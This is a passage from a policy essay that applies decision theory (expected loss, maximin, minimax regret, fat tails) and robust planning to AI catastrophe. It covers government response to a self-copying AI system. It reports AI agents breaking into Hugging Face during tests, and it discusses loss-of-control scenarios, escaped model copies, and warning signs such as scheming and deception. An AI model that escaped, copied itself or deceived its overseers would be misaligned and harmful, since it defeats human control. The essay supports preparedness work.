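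Multiplying probability by size, as the flood agency did, gives an expected loss of 20 units a year for the hospital attack and between 10 and 2,000 for the self-copying system. The two are equal when the system's yearly probability is 0.02 per cent, so a change from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent is enough to make it the bigger danger. Nobody has said which parts of the advisers' range are likelier, so we can't conclude that the system is probably the bigger danger just because almost all of the range lies above 0.02 per cent.

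The size of the loss is also a guess. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an economic model in which the right level of regulation depends on how much damage a new technology could do, and ask how anyone would estimate that damage beforehand. If the self-copying system caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100,000, the order would reverse at a probability of 0.2 per cent.

### What the money would buy

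Knowing which danger is bigger does not tell the government what to buy. Suppose it can afford one of these two measures:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital security | 5 | Halves the chance of an attack | 10 | 5 |
| Monitoring of cloud computers | 5 | Cuts the chance of the novel harm by a tenth | 1 to 200 | −4 to 195 |

Monitoring repays its cost if the novel harm has a yearly chance above 0.05 per cent, and it is a better purchase than hospital security above 0.1 per cent. Between 0.02 and 0.1 per cent, hospital security is the better purchase even though the novel harm is the bigger danger. If monitoring cut the chance by only a hundredth, it would not be the better purchase until the yearly chance reached 1 per cent. The government therefore needs to know how well monitoring works as much as how likely the catastrophe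 is, but nobody can test monitoring against a catastrophe that has never happened.

American regulators face this problem often. Since 1981 they have had to support significant rules with a cost-benefit analysis. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes this method as having a blind spot for harms whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence. Sometimes a range of estimates is enough to justify a rule. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having whatever the exact figure. Monitoring doesn't pass this test, because it costs 5 units and might save only one.

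### Four rules that disagree

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. These rules are easier to compare when the options differ more, so suppose the government can also restrict the most capable AI systems or ban them. A restriction would reduce AI's benefits by 10,000 units a year, for example by slowing medical research, and would limit the harm from the catastrophe to 40,000 units. A ban would reduce the benefits by 30,000 units a year and prevent the catastrophe.

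The table gives the total loss for each choice, including the expected loss from hospital attacks. A dangerous year is one in which the catastrophe would happen if the government did nothing to stop it.

| Choice | Loss in a harmless year | Loss in a dangerous year | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital security only | 15 | 100,015 | 69,995 |
| Restriction | 10,020 | 50,020 | 20,000 |
| Ban | 30,020 | 30,020 | 30,005 |

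Under the expected-loss rule, officials multiply each loss by its probability, add the results and choose the option with the smallest total. If 2 per cent of years are dangerous, the totals are 2,015 for hospital security, 10,820 for the restriction and 30,020 for the ban. Hospital security also has the smallest total at every lower probability, and the restriction would become the better choice only at about 17 per cent. The advisers' disagreement therefore does not affect this choice, although it does matter to the decision about monitoring.

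Apart from its need for a probability, the main objection to this rule is that it treats one loss of 100,000 as no worse than a thousand separate losses of 100. A country can recover from attacks on one hospital at a time, but might not recover if its banks, hospitals and power stations all failed together. Economists can answer this objection by measuring losses in welfare instead of money, but that leads to the problem described by the dismal theorem.

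Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The ban's worst outcome is 30,020, so the government would ban the systems. The rule ignores how likely the worst outcome is and how good the others are. If the restriction were unavailable, a government following maximin would accept losing 99,000 units every year under a ban to avoid a possible loss of 100,000.

Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one the government could have made in the same circumstances. If the government pays only for hospital security and the year is dangerous, it loses 100,015. A ban would have limited the loss to 30,020, so the regret is 69,995. The restriction's largest possible regret is 20,000, lower than that of any other option, so the government would choose it.

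The trouble with this rule is that an option nobody takes can change the decision. Suppose a company offers a defence system that prevents the catastrophe. It would cost 45,000 in a harmless year but only 5,000 in a dangerous one, because other countries would then pay to share it. The system's greatest regret is about 45,000, so the government turns it down. But the offer also raises the restriction's greatest regret to 45,000, while the ban's stays at 30,005. The government would switch from the restriction to the ban without having bought the system or learned anything new about AI.

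The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mix of the worst and best outcomes:

score = w × worst loss + (1 − w) × best loss

The weight w runs from 0 for an optimist to 1 for someone who considers only the worst. At a weight of 0.25, the scores are 25,015 for hospital security, 20,020 for the restriction and 30,020 for the ban, so the restriction is the best option because it has the lowest score. At 0.1 the best option is hospital security, and at 0.6 it is the ban. No evidence can show which weight is right, so an official can choose a policy first and then pick a weight that supports it. The weight also works exactly as a probability would in a table with two columns. An official who declines to guess how likely the catastrophe is but uses a weight of 0.25 acts as though the chance were 25 per cent, more than twelve times the advisers' highest figure.

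### When nobody knows the largest possible loss

The example assumes that the self-copying system would cause a loss of 100,000 units and no more. Without such a limit, expected loss may have no definite value. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 units adds 100 to the expected loss. If a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, it adds another 100, and if that pattern continues for ever larger losses, the total grows without limit. If each loss ten times as large is only a hundredth as likely as the one before, the additions are 100, 10, 1 and so on, and the total settles at about 111.

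A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. The economist Martin Weitzman studied how fat tails affect cost-benefit analysis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). His main result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns how much a society should give up today to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the future. The argument has three steps.

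1. An extra pound is worth more to people who have less. In the usual formula, with a typical figure of 2 for aversion to risk, halving people's consumption makes an extra pound worth four times as much to them. At 1 per cent of today's consumption it is worth 10,000 times as much, and there is no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary, so analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Even if the outcomes follow an ordinary bell curve, doubt about its width gives the forecast a fat tail. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it.
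3. As outcomes get worse, the value of the extra pound rises faster than their probability falls. The average value of the extra pound is therefore infinite.

In symbols, the average value is

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, f(y) is its probability density, η is the aversion to risk and β is a discount for delay. For severe losses, y is a large negative number. The term e^(−ηy) then grows exponentially, while f(y) shrinks only as a power of y.

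Weitzman did not think a society should pay an infinite amount to avoid catastrophe, so he set a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to a number similar to the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation. If the number is 100, people would want about 1 per cent more consumption to accept a 0.01 per cent chance of death. If it is 1,000, he calculated, a society facing a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe should give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33 per cent if the number is 100. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that he thought economists could know, at best, to within a factor of ten.

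The theorem needs three strong assumptions: the possible damage has no known limit, the value of an extra pound keeps rising as people approach ruin, and nothing analysts already know rules out an enormous spread of outcomes. Weitzman thought people should judge case by case whether these hold. Asteroids worried him less than climate change because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of about half a dozen comparable nightmares but thought none of them as critical as climate change, a judgement he said rested on little more than raw intuition. His reason for worrying less about asteroids does not apply to AI, because there is no long record of escaped systems.

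### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, answered in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), illustrates when it holds using rules for building near an earthquake fault. Planners who consider every earthquake expected at least once a century might keep houses 100 metres from the fault. If considering rarer earthquakes hardly changes that distance, they can stop there. In the case the dismal theorem describes, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and beyond, so no rule is ever best.

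Nordhaus showed that a fat tail makes the value of the extra pound infinite only if aversion to risk is high enough. In his simplified version, it must be at least 1 + k, where a higher k means a thinner tail. He estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and his estimates were mostly between 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, aversion to risk would have to be at least 4, twice the figure Weitzman used. But these were losses to single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, so they are weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once.

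Nordhaus also objected to the claim that an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable near ruin. If it did, people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept some tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. Finally, he pointed out that the theorem includes no policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes do not affect which policy is best. For instance, the benefits of monitoring cloud computers should not include preventing losses from an AI system too capable for monitoring to stop.

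*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) replied to the first of these papers. Weitzman was less committed to his mathematics than to the idea that analysts know little about extremes and that their answers depend on what they assume about them. He added that Nordhaus used the same formula for the value of consumption in his own climate models. If the formula fails near ruin, Nordhaus's results also depend on a doubtful formula.

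Nordhaus is more persuasive about the infinity, since it disappears if there is a limit on what survival is worth. Extreme outcomes still matter. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the social cost of carbon dioxide comes from the possibility that the climate is unusually sensitive to it, even without fat tails and after excluding outcomes with a probability of 1 per cent or less. An unlikely possibility can also account for most of the expected loss from the self-copying system. Suppose the government thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent and a one-in-ten chance that it is 2 per cent. The expected loss is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 2,000), or 209 units, and 200 of those come from the less likely case. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis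 should apply.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Nordhaus's asteroid illustrates a wider worry, that a very unlikely catastrophe can outrank likelier harms on expected loss if someone claims a large enough loss. Someone could describe a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million yearly chance and a loss of 10 billion units, perhaps by counting people who would never be born. Its expected loss would be 10,000 units, five times the highest figure for the self-copying system. Someone else could then claim a loss of a trillion units. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so large that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

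One response is to ignore every probability below some threshold. Weitzman considered such thresholds arbitrary, and officials can get around them by dividing a danger into parts. With a threshold of 0.01 per cent, they could split a danger with a 0.05 per cent chance into ten routes of 0.005 per cent each and ignore them all. Another response is to limit how much harm any outcome can count for. This prevents ever-larger claimed harms from dominating the decision, but it requires accepting that beyond a certain point more deaths make almost no difference.

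It is more useful to ask for evidence that paying would help. The mugger might be just as likely to cause the harm if you pay, and with no evidence either way the two possibilities cancel out. A government could likewise ask for a reason to think that a proposed AI safety measure lowers the risk more than it raises it.

The worry about Pascal's mugging has less force against AI than people often suggest. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38 per cent, or about 1 in 260, and governments routinely prepare for floods that are no likelier in a given year. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't dismiss the danger as too improbable to plan for. The worry does apply to measures with very small effects. A project that reduces a 0.01 per cent chance by a thousandth of its value changes it by one in ten million, and no test could show whether the project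 had done that or made the danger slightly worse.

### When the worst case should decide

If officials cannot assign any probabilities, they cannot calculate an expected loss. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers whether they should then use maximin. He starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for the rule:

- The decision-maker cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or has very little confidence in them.
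- The decision-maker cares little about what could be gained beyond the outcome that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that are almost impossible to accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example of a choice that meets all three conditions. You can choose an option where you either receive $100 or get shot, or one where you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, you should take the second, since the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so officials don't have to act on every disaster someone can describe.

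Sunstein answers several objections to maximin. Economists often say that it makes sense only for people with an infinite fear of risk. He replies that this objection assumes people know the probabilities, which they don't in these cases. Some economists also deny that such ignorance exists, because every choice implies a probability. Sunstein replies that making a choice doesn't show knowledge of the probabilities. His two Labradors make choices about cars and strangers, but nobody would infer that they know how likely an accident is.

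Sunstein thinks the strongest objection to maximin is that complete ignorance is rare, because regulators can often at least put a probability between, say, 1 and 5 per cent. He accepts this but thinks the rare cases matter. He ranks as weakest the objection that the rule is trivial when Rawls's second condition holds, since anyone would make a tiny sacrifice to avoid a disaster. But real precautions usually require large sacrifices. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much officials would give up to avoid it, which they can often answer without probabilities. Suppose one option could turn out as well as 10 or as badly as −5, and another as well as 15 or as badly as −6. Under maximin you would choose the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the five extra points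 at the top are valuable.

By these standards, the worst case gives the government a good reason to pay for monitoring but a poor one to ban the systems. Monitoring costs 5 units against a possible loss of 100,000. A ban costs 30,000 units every year, and people would care very much about that loss. The case for monitoring still depends on evidence that it would work.

Maximin also becomes expensive when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser but still very bad dangers, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the dangers it will almost certainly face.

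### Precautions with catastrophic risks of their own

A precaution may also create a new worst case. Sunstein warns that eliminating a technology's worst outcome can introduce uncertain risks or remove the chance of a "miracle". A country that bans advanced AI might lack a tool that would help it stop a pandemic, or might leave the technology to a less careful rival. A government with the power to shut down any computer network could use it against its opponents, and a hacker who gained that power could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

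Suppose the ban has some chance, however small, of causing a different catastrophe, also with a loss of 100,000 units. Its worst outcome is now 130,020, so a government following maximin would choose the restriction instead. If someone then imagines the restriction causing a similar catastrophe, its worst outcome rises above 110,000 and the government would switch to hospital security. The decision has changed twice because people imagined new catastrophes, though no one estimated how likely they were. Maximin is therefore a poor guide when every option could end in catastrophe, and officials have to judge which catastrophe is more plausible.

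Older arguments for precaution show how easily such judgments go wrong. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power, treating sun, wind and water as too doubtful to be more than side options. Sunstein thinks Elster's specific arguments have not held up, and says that genetically modified crops, one of Gardiner's main cases for precaution, also look like an outdated example. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a true catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among the possible cases.

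### Catastrophic or present harms from AI

People can put the worst AI outcomes first without believing they are likely. If the chance of human extinction by 2100 is 0.38 per cent, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is about 30 million, before counting anyone born later. Societies also made aircraft and medicines safer partly by investigating accidents, but nobody would survive to investigate an extinction. On this view, a government should spend first on preventing extinction.

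People who would put present harms first can accept these figures for the danger and still doubt the figures for the remedy. The government can count attacks on hospitals before and after it improves security, and change its approach if that fails. Its belief that monitoring cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and it might never find out. They can also argue from fairness. People who lose a job or a welfare payment because of a faulty AI system have already been harmed, often with little power to resist, and a government owes them something that it may not owe to the victims of an event that may never occur.

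Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who criticised extinction forecasts, view AI as a normal technology. They compare it to electricity, which changed the economy enormously but over decades. They argue that organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so people should have time to find faults and keep control. They therefore favour making society better at withstanding many kinds of accidents and attacks. They oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few companies because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

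The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives each side some support. People discovered and contained it, much as they do with other computer attacks. But the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. The normal-technology view is stronger for harms that depend on businesses and public services relying on AI than for harms that start inside a developer's laboratory.

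Many people reject the choice between the two kinds of harm because some measures reduce both. Suppose the government spends 5 units a year on keeping hospitals working when their computers fail and on investigating every serious AI incident. This cuts the expected loss from hospital attacks by 30 per cent, which saves 6 units. It also cuts the chance of the novel catastrophe by 2 per cent, which saves between 0.2 and 40 units. The spending saves more than it costs even at the advisers' lowest estimate, so people who disagree about the catastrophe can all support it.

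However, it is never the best of the three measures. Hospital security brings a larger net gain when the catastrophe's yearly chance is below 0.1 per cent, and monitoring does when the chance is higher. Some measures also serve only one of the two purposes. Checking recruitment software for racial bias does little to stop an AI system from copying itself, and limiting the training of the most capable models does little for someone already wrongly rejected by existing software. Shared measures are a good place to start, and governments can look for others that would work well in many possible futures, but the two sides will still disagree about how to spend the rest of the money.

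### Facts, values and decision rules

Some of these disagreements would shrink with better evidence, while others would survive even if everyone accepted the same facts.

| Question in dispute | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Could hosting companies remove an AI system that had copied itself? | Fact |
| How much would monitoring reduce the danger? | Fact |
| How quickly will organisations hand important work to AI? | Fact |
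| How much do people who may never be born matter? | Value |
| Does a government owe more to people whom AI has already harmed? | Value |
| How much extra weight should the worst outcome get? | Decision rule |
| Who must prove their case when there is little evidence? | Decision rule |

Some value judgments, such as Weitzman's figure for the worth of civilisation, look like facts because they appear in a calculation as numbers. Researchers can measure how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death, but that does not show how much humanity's survival is worth.

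Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that anyone deciding whether to deploy an advanced AI system should write down the argument that the system is safe, how they framed the decision, and why they chose that frame. They were able to apply the method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they haven't yet tried the tests they designed to check whether a decision-maker understands the case.

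Officials can also find the source of a disagreement by agreeing to assume one fact at a time. Suppose both sides accept, for the sake of argument, a 1 per cent yearly chance that the self-copying system will cause the catastrophe. Monitoring would then bring a net gain of 95 units, compared with 5 for hospital security. An adviser who still prefers hospital security may doubt that monitoring would cut the chance by a tenth, which is a factual dispute. If she accepts that figure too, she may think the government's first duty is to today's patients, or she may refuse to spend public money on the basis of probabilities nobody can check. In either case, more research on self-copying AI would not change her mind.

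## How governments choose preparations that work across many futures

People who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still support the same preparation if it would work acceptably whichever of them is right. Such a preparation is called robust, even if some other preparation would do better in each future. But a preparation can look robust only because nobody has checked the futures in which it fails.

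In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND describe robust decision making, a way to check a policy by searching for the conditions that would make it fail. Analysts ordinarily predict what will probably happen and pick the best policy for that prediction. Robust decision making has the same aim as Dewar's assumption-based planning, but a computer does much of the searching.

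### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

The method runs in a loop:

1. Officials propose some policies and decide what would count as failure.
2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model of hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain numbers.
3. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails.
4. Officials revise the policy to deal with those futures, and the analysts run it again.
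5. Officials compare the policies that remain by what they cost and which failures they leave.

Suppose ten copies of the self-copying AI system are running when somebody notices them. The government fails if the number of copies passes 10,000 before it can order cloud companies to delete them, or if more than half of the copies are in countries where its orders have no effect. Nobody knows how fast the copies would multiply or where they would go, so the analysts combine five doubling times (one, two, three, four and five days) with five shares of copies abroad (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent), which gives 25 futures.

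| Policy | Days needed to act | Futures in which it works | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply to a court for each order | 20 | 9 of 25 | 1 |
| Emergency powers over cloud companies | 5 | 15 of 25 | 2 |
| Emergency powers and agreements with allies | 5 | 20 of 25 | 4 |

Ten doublings turn 10 copies into 10,240, so a government that needs 20 days fails whenever the copies double every two days or faster. Emergency powers solve that problem. The policy then fails only when 70 or 90 per cent of the copies are abroad, so officials can work on the foreign copies next. If allied countries host a third of those copies and agree to delete them, the policy also works at 70 per cent but still fails at 90 per cent. In that case, officials might do better to spend money on helping hospitals work without their computers.

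Success in 20 of the 25 futures does not mean an 80 per cent chance of success, because the analysts chose the five foreign shares. If they had tried more values above 70 per cent, the policy would have scored worse. The results are more useful for showing what someone must believe to prefer one policy to another. An official who thinks the agreements with allies are a waste of money has to argue that the copies would mostly stay at home, or that too few would go to allied countries for the agreements to matter, and other people can examine either claim.

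In 2008, RAND applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a dry and fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency had a 25-year plan that relied on recycled water, groundwater and imports. David Groves, Lempert and colleagues tested it against hundreds of futures. The plan became very expensive in futures that combined a drier local climate, smaller deliveries of imported water, and less rain soaking into the ground. Managers did not need to agree on a climate forecast to see that the agency could avoid most of these failures by using water more efficiently, replenishing more groundwater early on, and revising the plan as evidence about the climate came in.

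Robust decision making is less useful when analysts already have good probabilities, or when officials have only one or two options. It also needs a model that can calculate what a policy would do in each future. Hydrologists know roughly how much less water reaches an aquifer when rainfall drops by a tenth, but nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system would spread or how companies would react when frightened. The simple model of doubling copies leaves out nearly everything that would matter.

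### Rating what a government can do

Mengesha and colleagues kept the idea of testing options against many futures but replaced the computer model with human judgement. They took the 28 scenarios in their library and listed 65 capabilities a government might need in a crisis. Each capability pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "compute" means cutting off an AI system's computing power.

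A rater then answers five questions about each capability in each scenario:

| Criterion | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does this scenario create a need for the capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government put it together in time without specific preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
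| Externalities | How much harm would using it do? | 1 to 3 |

If the capability is not applicable, the rater leaves the other answers blank. The rater scores effectiveness and externalities separately because an average would hide important differences. For example, shutting down a large data centre might stop the copies but also cut off a hospital's records. An average would make this powerful and dangerous measure look mediocre.

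A government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers and count the scenarios in which each capability passes:

| Rule | What a capability needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 2 or less |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of 2 or less |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 |
| No substitute | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
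| Worst case | As for "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Suppose a rater gives the data-centre shutdown 3 for effectiveness and 2 for externalities. The shutdown passes the first two rules and fails "do no harm". If the rater raises externalities to 3 because patients would die, the shutdown fails the first three rules. It could still pass the last two, which don't include externalities. A government that used either of those two rules would need to check separately for damage its own measures might do.

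### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each judgement, and present the results mainly to illustrate the method.

In the pilot, coordination ranked near the top under most rules. The two leading capabilities were mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The order was very different under the "decisive only" rule. Mobilising institutions met that rule in about one scenario in 28 (4 per cent), while containing an AI system already in use met it in about nine in 28 (32 per cent). Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario but rarely resolves a crisis by itself.

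Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could therefore start on coordination before it has decided how much risk to accept. This is sensible, since naming a lead department and collecting telephone numbers takes few resources. But the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five rules accept a capability with an effectiveness of 2, so a capability that raters consider moderately useful in many scenarios has a good chance of being accepted by all four.

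The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, and the worst of them required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, and they succeeded or failed independently, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, the figure rises to 89 per cent. On this view, a government that has only ten of the 12 gains little protection.

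The count of 12 depends partly on how the team defined "necessary". A capability qualifies if the response would fail without it, or without other measures that depend on it. If cutting off computing power is necessary, then so is anything officials need to do first, such as finding the copies. This definition is reasonable, but one necessary measure at the end of a chain can add several to the count. Raters also assumed that every later measure in the chain was already in place, so the scores may be too high for a government that lacks most of them.

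The pilot also compared what each kind of crisis required with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for AI-assisted concentration of power, but only 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyber attacks. The difference is plausible, because countries already have public health agencies and cyber response teams, but no agency has practice at removing an AI system that resists removal.

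### Weights that nobody chose

Mengesha and colleagues did not weight their scenarios, because weighting would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. They concede that the results are still not neutral. Each danger counts in proportion to the number of scenarios about it, as in the American planning scenarios, which were heavy on terrorism.

A library might contain eight loss-of-control scenarios and 20 others. If containment is useful in only those eight, it passes in 8 of 28 scenarios, or 29 per cent. If another team splits each loss-of-control scenario into two, one at home and one abroad, containment passes in 16 of 36, or 44 per cent, even though nothing about AI has changed.

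The same problem affects what the library leaves out. Mengesha and colleagues mostly looked for crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, because these are easier to respond to, so the library gives little weight to a slow loss of human influence over the economy. Their scenarios also assume considerable AI progress. In a first comparison with the British government's five worlds for 2030, the match with "Slow Burn", in which AI advances slowly, was only 14 per cent.

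Officials cannot get rid of the weights, but they can find out whether the weights matter. Suppose coordination is useful in five of the eight loss-of-control scenarios and 15 of the 20 others. It passes in 71 per cent of the library and easily beats containment. If w is the share of the total weight given to loss of control, coordination scores

0.625w + 0.75(1 − w)

and containment scores w. The two are equal when w is about 67 per cent. Anyone who would put containment first on this rule must therefore give loss of control at least two thirds of the weight. Few people would, so the order is fairly safe. If the two had been equal at 30 per cent, the ranking would have depended on how many scenarios the team happened to write.

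### Following one escaped system

Officials can't learn whom to call in an emergency from a score for "contain × compute". *The case for AI loss of control response planning*, a RAND paper from October 2025 by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, argued that governments should write a plan for losing control of an AI and offered an outline to start from. One such emergency would be an unreleased model copying itself from its developer's servers to rented cloud computers in Britain and several other countries.

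Somebody has to detect an AI incident before anyone can respond to it, and the developer may not be the one who does. According to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had contained the intrusion after the agents took more than 17,000 actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception, so that technical staff and executives can agree on responses before a model crosses a critical threshold. These signs are most useful to people who can watch the model closely. A cloud company might see only an unusual but paying customer, and a hospital might see only a computer that has stopped working.

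The plan therefore needs a place where these observations are collected. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, told Parliament in January that the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not provide one. Under the bill, whether an incident was reportable depended on its effects, such as how many users lost service and for how long. A small incident with a strange cause could fall below the reporting threshold, and no one was required to tell the AI Security Institute, the government's specialists in advanced AI. PauseAI UK wanted the national cyber incident team to inform the institute within 72 hours. That would help people learn from failures in ordinary systems, but it may be too slow for AI copies that double every day, since they would multiply eightfold in that time.

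Responsibility for an escaped AI system could fall to the cyber security agency, the police, the intelligence services or the department for technology. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance. CNAS (2025), an American national security think tank, recommends that the White House's science office and the National Security Council jointly lead a standing group with contingency plans for AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that American developers notify a government agency of incidents, and that the agency then help change the developer's safety procedures.

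A duty to report helps only if the agency that receives the report can act on it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it doesn't give the state a team that can find and remove copies of a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise but is mainly a research body. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) calls for such institutes to have formal duties in a crisis and the money to carry them out.

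In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded that the British government lacked the legal powers it would need in an AI emergency. *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker's law-firm summary of the report, lists powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might pull the existing levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The report made 34 proposals for a planned AI bill.

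Restricting access to a model would help if criminals were using it through the developer's website, but not if they were using copies on other companies' servers. In that case, power over data centres would be more useful. TechRound reports that the MP Alex Sobel, backed by 11 MPs, proposed an amendment to the cyber security bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This would only affect copies in Britain.

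Governments also need a technical means of using a legal power. PauseAI UK pointed out that the bill did not require operators of essential services to be able to switch off their AI systems, or to have a fallback if they did. An electricity company with no fallback has a strong reason to keep a compromised system running, and ministers may hesitate to have a suspect system switched off if that would cause a blackout.

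Such powers are dangerous if misused. Chatham House proposes letting courts and the public scrutinise their use, and having the powers take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Automatic activation saves time, but a badly chosen condition could shut down a data centre that is working normally.

**Recovery.** Suppose the government acts and cloud companies delete 99.9 per cent of an AI system's 10,000 copies. If the remaining ten double every week, there will be more than 10,000 again after ten weeks. Officials therefore need a way to check that the copies are gone, and they must restore hospitals and banks without letting any remaining copies back in. In May 2026 Gruetzemacher, one of the designers of the Intelligence Rising game, proposed a framework that splits this into two jobs, which are to contain and neutralise the system and to have infrastructure and institutions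 that limit the damage in the meantime.

The precedents for containment are only partly encouraging. When the WannaCry malware spread around the world in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, a researcher stopped most of it by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Chatham House classifies the response to WannaCry as networked, meaning that experts in different places worked together, and the response to COVID-19 as improvised. The network was valuable, but its members were also lucky that WannaCry could not change its own code to remove the weakness.

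Recovery also includes what governments agree afterwards. Chatham House recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis creates the will to sign them. The United States had a complete draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For an AI emergency, a draft could specify how one country would ask another to delete copies of an AI system on its territory. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises do not reliably produce good rules, and people tend to remember the ones that did.

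### Rehearsals and inventories

Governments can test some of their preparations before a real AI system escapes. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times. Players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response. RAND designs these exercises so that the event is both an acute crisis and a sign of how far AI has developed. Officials in that position have two decisions to make at once, because a measure that ends the immediate emergency may do nothing about the next, more capable system.

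Running the same crisis with four groups is better than running it once, because a choice that only one group makes may reflect a single forceful player. But four is still a small number, and the players know that nobody will lose power or die if they are wrong. An exercise is therefore better at revealing a missing plan than at predicting what ministers would do.

Acting on what an exercise reveals is the harder part. Britain still lacked adequate contact tracing four years after its MERS exercise. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants regular AI exercises that include the leading companies. Governments should also assign each fault to a named person with a deadline for fixing it, or the same faults will reappear in the next exercise.

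Britain could record the results in an inventory it already has, the National Capabilities Assessment. It describes what the government can do in an emergency, whatever the cause, and complements the risk register's scores for likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and a red team challenged it for the first time. The Cabinet Office led the assessment with help from the Government Office for Science.

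The register treats AI as a chronic risk, so Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment Britain's only current route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. But the assessment has no AI scenarios to test the 23 capabilities against, and no body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. A capability such as restoring electricity would probably pass anyway, but the assessment might never consider one such as finding copies of a model on rented servers.

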